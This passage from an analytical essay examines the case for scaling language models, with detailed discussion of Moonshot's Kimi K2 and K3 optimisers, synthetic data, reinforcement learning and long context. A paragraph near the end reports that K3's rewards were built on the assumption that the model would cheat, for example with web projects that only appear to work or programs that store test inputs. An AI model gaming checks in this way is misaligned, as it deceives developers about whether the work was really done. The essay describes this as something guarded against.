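The study also covered only base models, which have been pre-trained but not fine-tuned. Huang and colleagues left out the fine-tuned models that people use because fine-tuning makes models worse at predicting arbitrary text, and therefore at compressing it. But developers fine-tune models to make them more useful. A model can therefore get better at its work while getting worse at compression, which is a problem for anyone who equates ability with compression.

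Even the linear relationship between compression and ability may not hold. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found a logarithmic relationship for programming ability. The models of 2024 covered a fairly narrow range, so a curve could have looked straight. Predicting what a much lower loss would bring requires knowing which shape is right.

Li reports a more ambitious version of the compression argument from Ming Li, an authority on Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that can produce a given piece of data). Ming Li thinks a compressor that reached this limit would very likely be AGI. But no program can compute the limit in general, so nobody can say how far today's models are from it.

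Li also says that large models compress their training data more than a thousandfold. This ratio compares the size of the data with the size of the model, and nobody can recover the data from the model alone. At the 2.71 bits per token that the scaling law predicts for a 10^26 FLOP model, lossless compression shrinks ordinary text only about twelvefold, not counting the size of the model itself.

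### Hallucination as a test case

According to Zhang's summary of his view, LeCun also expected larger models to make things up more often. Yang expected scaling to cure the problem. Pan and colleagues offer a way to judge between them by treating a model as a store of limited size. Storing a fact saves bits each time it comes up, so the best use of the space is to store common facts first. Rarer facts don't fit, and when someone asks about one, the model can only produce a plausible guess.

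They tested this on artificial data in which some facts appeared far more often than others. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently got a fact wrong if it appeared fewer than 508 times, however often the model went through the data. Larger models learned rarer facts. They found the same pattern when they trained models on real web text and asked them about obscure subjects.

On facts, Yang was closer to the truth than LeCun, since larger models make fewer errors. They still make some, because there are always rarer facts. The result also gives some support to LeCun's complaint about waste, because which facts a model learns depends on how often they appear, and a rare fact about a dangerous drug interaction may matter more than a common one about a film star.

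Limited storage space probably explains less of the hallucination in the largest models. Pan and colleagues cite an estimate that a model can store up to 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which would give a model with a trillion parameters room for about 250 gigabytes of facts. They list other causes of hallucination, including errors in the training data and fine-tuning on unfamiliar material. Their theory also doesn't cover reasoning. Yang's confidence that scale will solve the whole problem goes well beyond this evidence.

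### What "scaling" means

People use "scaling" for at least three claims. The most modest is that a model's error falls predictably as its size and data grow. Another is advice that researchers should prefer methods that improve with more computation. A third is a forecast that continuing this way will lead to AGI.

The claim about error rests on measurements, so it does not need a first principle. As Patel's believer points out, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from much smaller training runs. Yang's "first principle" is a form of the advice. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had made a similar case in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that general methods that use computation outperform attempts to build human knowledge into machines.

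Sutton is an example of someone who believes in methods that scale but thinks large language models are the wrong one. According to Li, he now thinks these models are not a promising route to AGI and prefers LeCun's idea of a world model.

To get from the advice to the forecast, Yang needs to show that models will have enough to learn from and that lower error will keep leading to new abilities. A framework that can express any problem is not enough, because a giant table of answers to every possible question could do the same, and nobody could fill it in.

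Yang says that some designs, such as BERT, are not worth scaling. He also said that the best video generators of early 2024 used about a tenth of the computation of language models because most of their designs did not merit more. So scale alone is not enough, and researchers must first find a design worth scaling. Part of his test can be applied in advance, since BERT's lack of generality was clear without enlarging it. But it is much harder to know whether a design will keep improving with more computation without trying it.

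The bigger problem is that Yang kept broadening what he meant by "scaling". In early 2024 he said that mixtures of experts and synthetic data merely change the relationships within the scaling law. On that view, almost any technical improvement is a kind of scaling. By September 2024, after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, he was calling scaling the only consistent principle in 70 or 80 years of AI, and he now used the word to mean adding computation.

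In Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*, Yang said people had worried that the best data was used up, and that o1 went a long way towards showing how to continue. He also admitted that its gains were less linear and less certain than GPT-4's. He was therefore extending the word "scaling" to a method that did not yet have the predictability that made the original scaling laws impressive.

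Tang went further at the 2026 summit. According to ChinaTalk, he distinguished between scaling the known, by adding more data, and "scaling the unknown", by discovering new paradigms. If discovering new paradigms counts as scaling, then scaling can fail only if all progress stops.

The best defence is the comparison with Moore's law. Chipmakers kept it going by replacing one technique with another, and nobody accused them of cheating. But Moore's law was always about the number of transistors on a chip. Yang has no such fixed measure, because both what goes in and what is supposed to improve have changed. Patel makes a fairer point on Yang's behalf when he says the sceptics never said in advance what they expected either. Those who now explain GPT-4 as a huge lookup table did not predict that such a table could do so much.

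Yang has never said what would count against "about 0", but some results would. Several laboratories might use a hundred times more computation for reinforcement learning, on tasks with reliable rewards, and find that their models stopped improving or improved only on the kinds of task that earned rewards. If no other use of computation took over within a few years, Yang would have been wrong even in his broad sense.

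Yang set one deadline when he said in February 2024 that self-improving AI and a unified world model would take two to three years. That period ends in February 2027. If they haven't arrived by then, he will have been wrong about the pace, but he could still say that scaling will produce them later. Patel is easier to hold to his 70% estimate because he gave a year for it.

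## Whether other sources of training signal have replaced human text

Moonshot has tried most of the substitutes that Yang proposed and has published a good deal about the results, so its models since 2024 are a fair test of his argument. They still start from human text, but the company now gets more out of that text and does more training afterwards.

### Learning more from each token

Yang's claim that one piece of data is now worth two rests on Muon, the optimiser Moonshot adopted in 2025. The standard optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters as one object. *Kimi K2* describes how Muon adds the newest adjustment to a fading sum of earlier ones, then applies a procedure called Newton–Schulz that gives every direction in the matrix about the same strength. If the raw adjustment had a strength of 10 in one direction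 and 0.1 in another, it would move the matrix almost entirely in the first direction. After Newton–Schulz, it moves the matrix about equally in both. This may help because the weak directions carry rarer patterns, which are mostly what a good model still has to learn.

Moonshot's tests on models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters showed a consistent twofold speedup over AdamW, according to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025). The company measured the speedup as a saving in computation. For a model of fixed size, halving the computation also halves the training text, which is the saving Yang was describing. A developer who also shrinks the model to suit the reduced computation saves only about 30% of the text.

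Other researchers found much smaller gains. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that the newer optimisers' speedup over AdamW was 1.3 to 1.4 times for models under a billion parameters and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, the speedup would almost disappear at the size of Kimi K2. *Hyperparameter Transfer* disputes the trend, reporting that the gains last if researchers properly adjust settings such as the learning rate as the model grows, but disappear quickly if they don't. It also found that the best model for a given computing budget is larger with these optimisers than with AdamW-style ones. Training a larger model on the same budget uses less text, which suits a developer who is running short of text.

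The biggest comparison so far is in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), which went up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP and included a model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Muon matched or beat AdamW, and it kept improving with larger batches (more tokens between updates to the model) while AdamW did not. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) had already found that Muon wastes less data than AdamW when batches are large, as they have to be on big clusters of chips. Still, these results are weaker than the doubling Yang describes, and K2's training run was about sixty times larger than the biggest in the 2026 comparison. K2 shows that Muon works at that size but not how much text it saved, because nobody trains such a model twice to compare optimisers. The benefit is probably real and somewhere between 10% and Yang's factor of two.

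*Kimi K3* (2026) reports a further gain of about 2.5 times over K2. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer explains that this means K3's design reaches K2's loss with 2.5 times less computation. Moonshot credits the architecture, data and training recipe jointly. Part of the gain probably comes from K3's larger pool of experts (896 in each layer, against 384 in K2). Adding experts works much like making the model bigger, so it doesn't lower the minimum loss set by the amount of text.

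### Text that models write

A model trained on its own output can get worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for several generations. Rare material vanished first, and the later models wrote repetitive nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse. Sampling explains part of it. Something that occurs once in ten thousand sentences will be missing from a random sample of ten thousand more than a third of the time, in which case the next model can't learn it.

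Developers don't usually throw their human text away, though. Even in Shumailov's experiments, keeping a tenth of the original data made the damage much milder. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two approaches, one that replaced the old data with model output in each generation and one that added the output to the old data. For a simple linear model, they proved that replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulates, successive generations add errors in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total never passes 1.65 times the first error. Small language models behaved similarly. So mixing can prevent collapse, but that doesn't mean the model learns anything new.

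Moonshot's method for K2 stays close to human writing. A language model rewrites an article passage by passage, in another style or from another point of view, and an automatic check compares the result with the original. To compare this with repeating the raw text, Moonshot tested an early version of K2 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model scored 23.76% after ten passes through the raw text, 27.39% after ten passes through a single rewritten version, and 28.94% after one pass through ten different rewritten versions.

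The middle figure is surprising because about 70% of the improvement came from rewriting the text once, even though the model still read that version ten times, as it had the original. Variety can therefore explain only the remaining 30% or so. The rewritten text may have stated the facts more clearly, or the model that rewrote it may have added information from its own training.

This is one small test of factual recall. In practice Moonshot rewrote each body of text at most twice, and *Kimi K2* lists invented facts and extending the method to other kinds of source among the unsolved problems. Two rewritings would at most triple the supply of text, which covers about a year and a half if the need for text doubles every year. Rewriting also can't supply what nobody wrote down. Records of models using software tools are rare on the web, so Moonshot generated demonstrations, partly in simulated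 environments.

### Reinforcement learning

*Kimi k1.5*, Moonshot's January 2025 report, repeats Yang's argument from two months earlier that a model can get past the limit on data by exploring and earning rewards.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training step. The program draws 48 mathematics problems, and the model attempts each one 16 times, writing out its reasoning before it answers. A checker gives each correct answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The program then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences, with a limit on how much any one step can count.

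If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, each attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time, and the developer has to find harder ones as it improves. The feedback also contains little information. A training step can generate 11 million tokens, but the checker returns only 768 right-or-wrong verdicts, which carry at most 768 bits.

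This may replace the shortage of text with a shortage of good problems. Khatri and colleagues had about 53,000 problems and went through them repeatedly. The difficulty is common enough that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) is devoted entirely to it.

For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, they found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as computation C grows:

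R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times Cmid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), and it closely predicted the second half. Reinforcement learning therefore now has some of the predictability that Yang found lacking in OpenAI's o1.

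The ceiling is a bigger problem for Yang. With the best recipe, A was 0.61, so unlimited training would bring this model of 8 billion parameters to about 61% on new problems of the same kind, well below the unavoidable limit of 100%. Better methods can raise the ceiling. In one test, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, but larger models need more text in pre-training, so reinforcement learning doesn't fully escape the limited supply of text.

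A more basic doubt is whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model of 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

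For example, a base model that finds the solution to a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of finding it at least once in 128 attempts. If training has made the model stop using the approach that works, more attempts won't help. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems in one test. It had answered 25 of them correctly, and for 24 of those, at least one attempt was sound throughout.

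The finding is consistent with how the training works, since a model earns no reward for a solution it never produces. But this doesn't mean that the base model sets a permanent limit. Learning to solve easier problems may let a model occasionally solve harder ones, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the base model in this way. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models that answered in a single reply, and they suggested longer training and tasks with many rounds of action. A strict limit is also hard to reconcile with models that now prove new theorems, though nobody outside the companies knows what the base versions of those models could do in a thousand attempts.

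The distinction matters less for most users than for theory. Someone who asks a model to fix a program wants the first attempt to work, and can't read through 128 versions to find a good one.

### Long context

Kimi K3 accepts 1,048,576 tokens, and the billion that Yang spoke of in 2024 is almost a thousand times that. The obstacle is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. Ordinary attention compares every token with all those before it, so an input a thousand times longer needs a million times as many comparisons.

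K3 avoids most of this work. In 69 of its 93 layers, it keeps a memory of fixed size however long the input is. Such a memory has to lose detail, as 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* points out, so the other 24 layers still use the whole input to recover exact passages. Yang's slogan was "lossless long context", yet about three quarters of the layers in his newest model are lossy by design. The remaining layers would need nearly 28 terabytes of memory for a billion tokens, because by codepointer's figures they store 27,648 bytes for each token. A full window takes about 29 gigabytes.

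How well K3 uses its million-token window depends on the test. On BrowseComp, which asks a model to find obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 90.4% when it kept everything in the window and 91.2% when it condensed earlier material after 300,000 tokens, according to codepointer. So it stays accurate with a very long input, but the extra room didn't raise its score on this test. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* lists a score of 70% on AA-LCR, which requires reasoning across documents totalling about 100,000 tokens. That is a vendor's page, but if the figure is right, K3 gets almost a third of the questions wrong with only a tenth of its window full.

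Long context has also created a new need for data. 许 (2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, describes how Moonshot lengthened the training inputs in stages, from 8,000 tokens to a million, and made artificial tasks with clues scattered across the whole input. The K3 report warns that a longer context window doesn't teach a model to carry out long tasks.

### Where the effort went in Kimi K3

According to the K3 report, Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes to train and evaluate the model. A sandbox is a temporary, isolated computer on which the model can install software, edit files and run tests. The sandboxes had about 1.5 million configurations, so K3 practised on a far wider range of work than the mathematics problems of 2024.

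Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions of the model, one for each combination of task type (general, agentic or coding) and three effort levels. It then merged them into one. The final model generates its own attempts, and the reward for each token depends on how likely the matching specialist would have been to produce that token. This gives far more feedback than a single score per attempt. Yue and colleagues had found that learning from a stronger model, unlike reinforcement learning, can add new ways of reasoning, although K3's teachers come from the same model family.

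Checking the model's work is still the hard part, as Yang said it would be in November 2024. Codepointer reports that Moonshot designed its rewards on the assumption that the model would cheat. The model gets no reward for a web project that only appears to work, and it loses marks if a program written to run fast uses tricks such as storing the test inputs. K3 is strongest on tasks where such checks are possible. It scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, against 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On research-level reasoning, it was well behind the leading American models. That may reflect which tasks it was rewarded for, or a smaller budget for pre-training.

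Nobody outside Moonshot can tell which, because the company has not disclosed how many tokens, chips or GPU-hours it used in pre-training. The number of sandboxes can't substitute for those figures, because it includes sandboxes used for evaluation, and a sandbox can be waiting for the model up to 98% of the time. Moonshot has also continued to increase model size, and K3 uses more than three times as many parameters on each token as K2 did.

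### Yang's forecasts so far

In February 2024 Yang expected a model trained with 10^26 FLOP within a year. Moonshot's K2, released seventeen months later, used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of that amount. K3 has probably not reached 10^26 FLOP in pre-training either, because with 104 billion active parameters it would have needed 160 trillion tokens. If Yang meant the industry as a whole, he was about right, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI passed 10^26 FLOP with Grok 3, released in February 2025.

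He also thought that by 2025 or 2026, most of a model's computation might go into data made by models. The best public figure for 2025 is far lower. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 3.75% as much computation for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for pre-training. But they also report that OpenAI increased its computation for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Starting from DeepSeek's share, two tenfold increases would mean that reinforcement learning used almost four times as much computation as pre-training. The forecast could have come true at some companies in 2026, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

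Yang's boldest forecast was that by February 2027, AI would keep improving without human data. K3 is a partial step towards this. According to Kimi's announcement, an early version did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on its chips. The model was helping to build its successor, but people chose the task and could measure the result, and the model had already been trained on human text. With two months left, Yang looks too optimistic about the date.

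A shortage of text has not halted overall AI progress so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend.

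The index can't show which substitute caused the improvement, because developers make several changes at once between one model and the next. They add computation, clean up and rewrite their text, improve the optimiser, extend reinforcement learning and lengthen the model's reasoning before it answers. Separating these effects would require training large models that differ in only one respect and publishing the results. Even Moonshot, which publishes more than most developers, reports its 2.5-fold gain from K2 to K3 as a single number.
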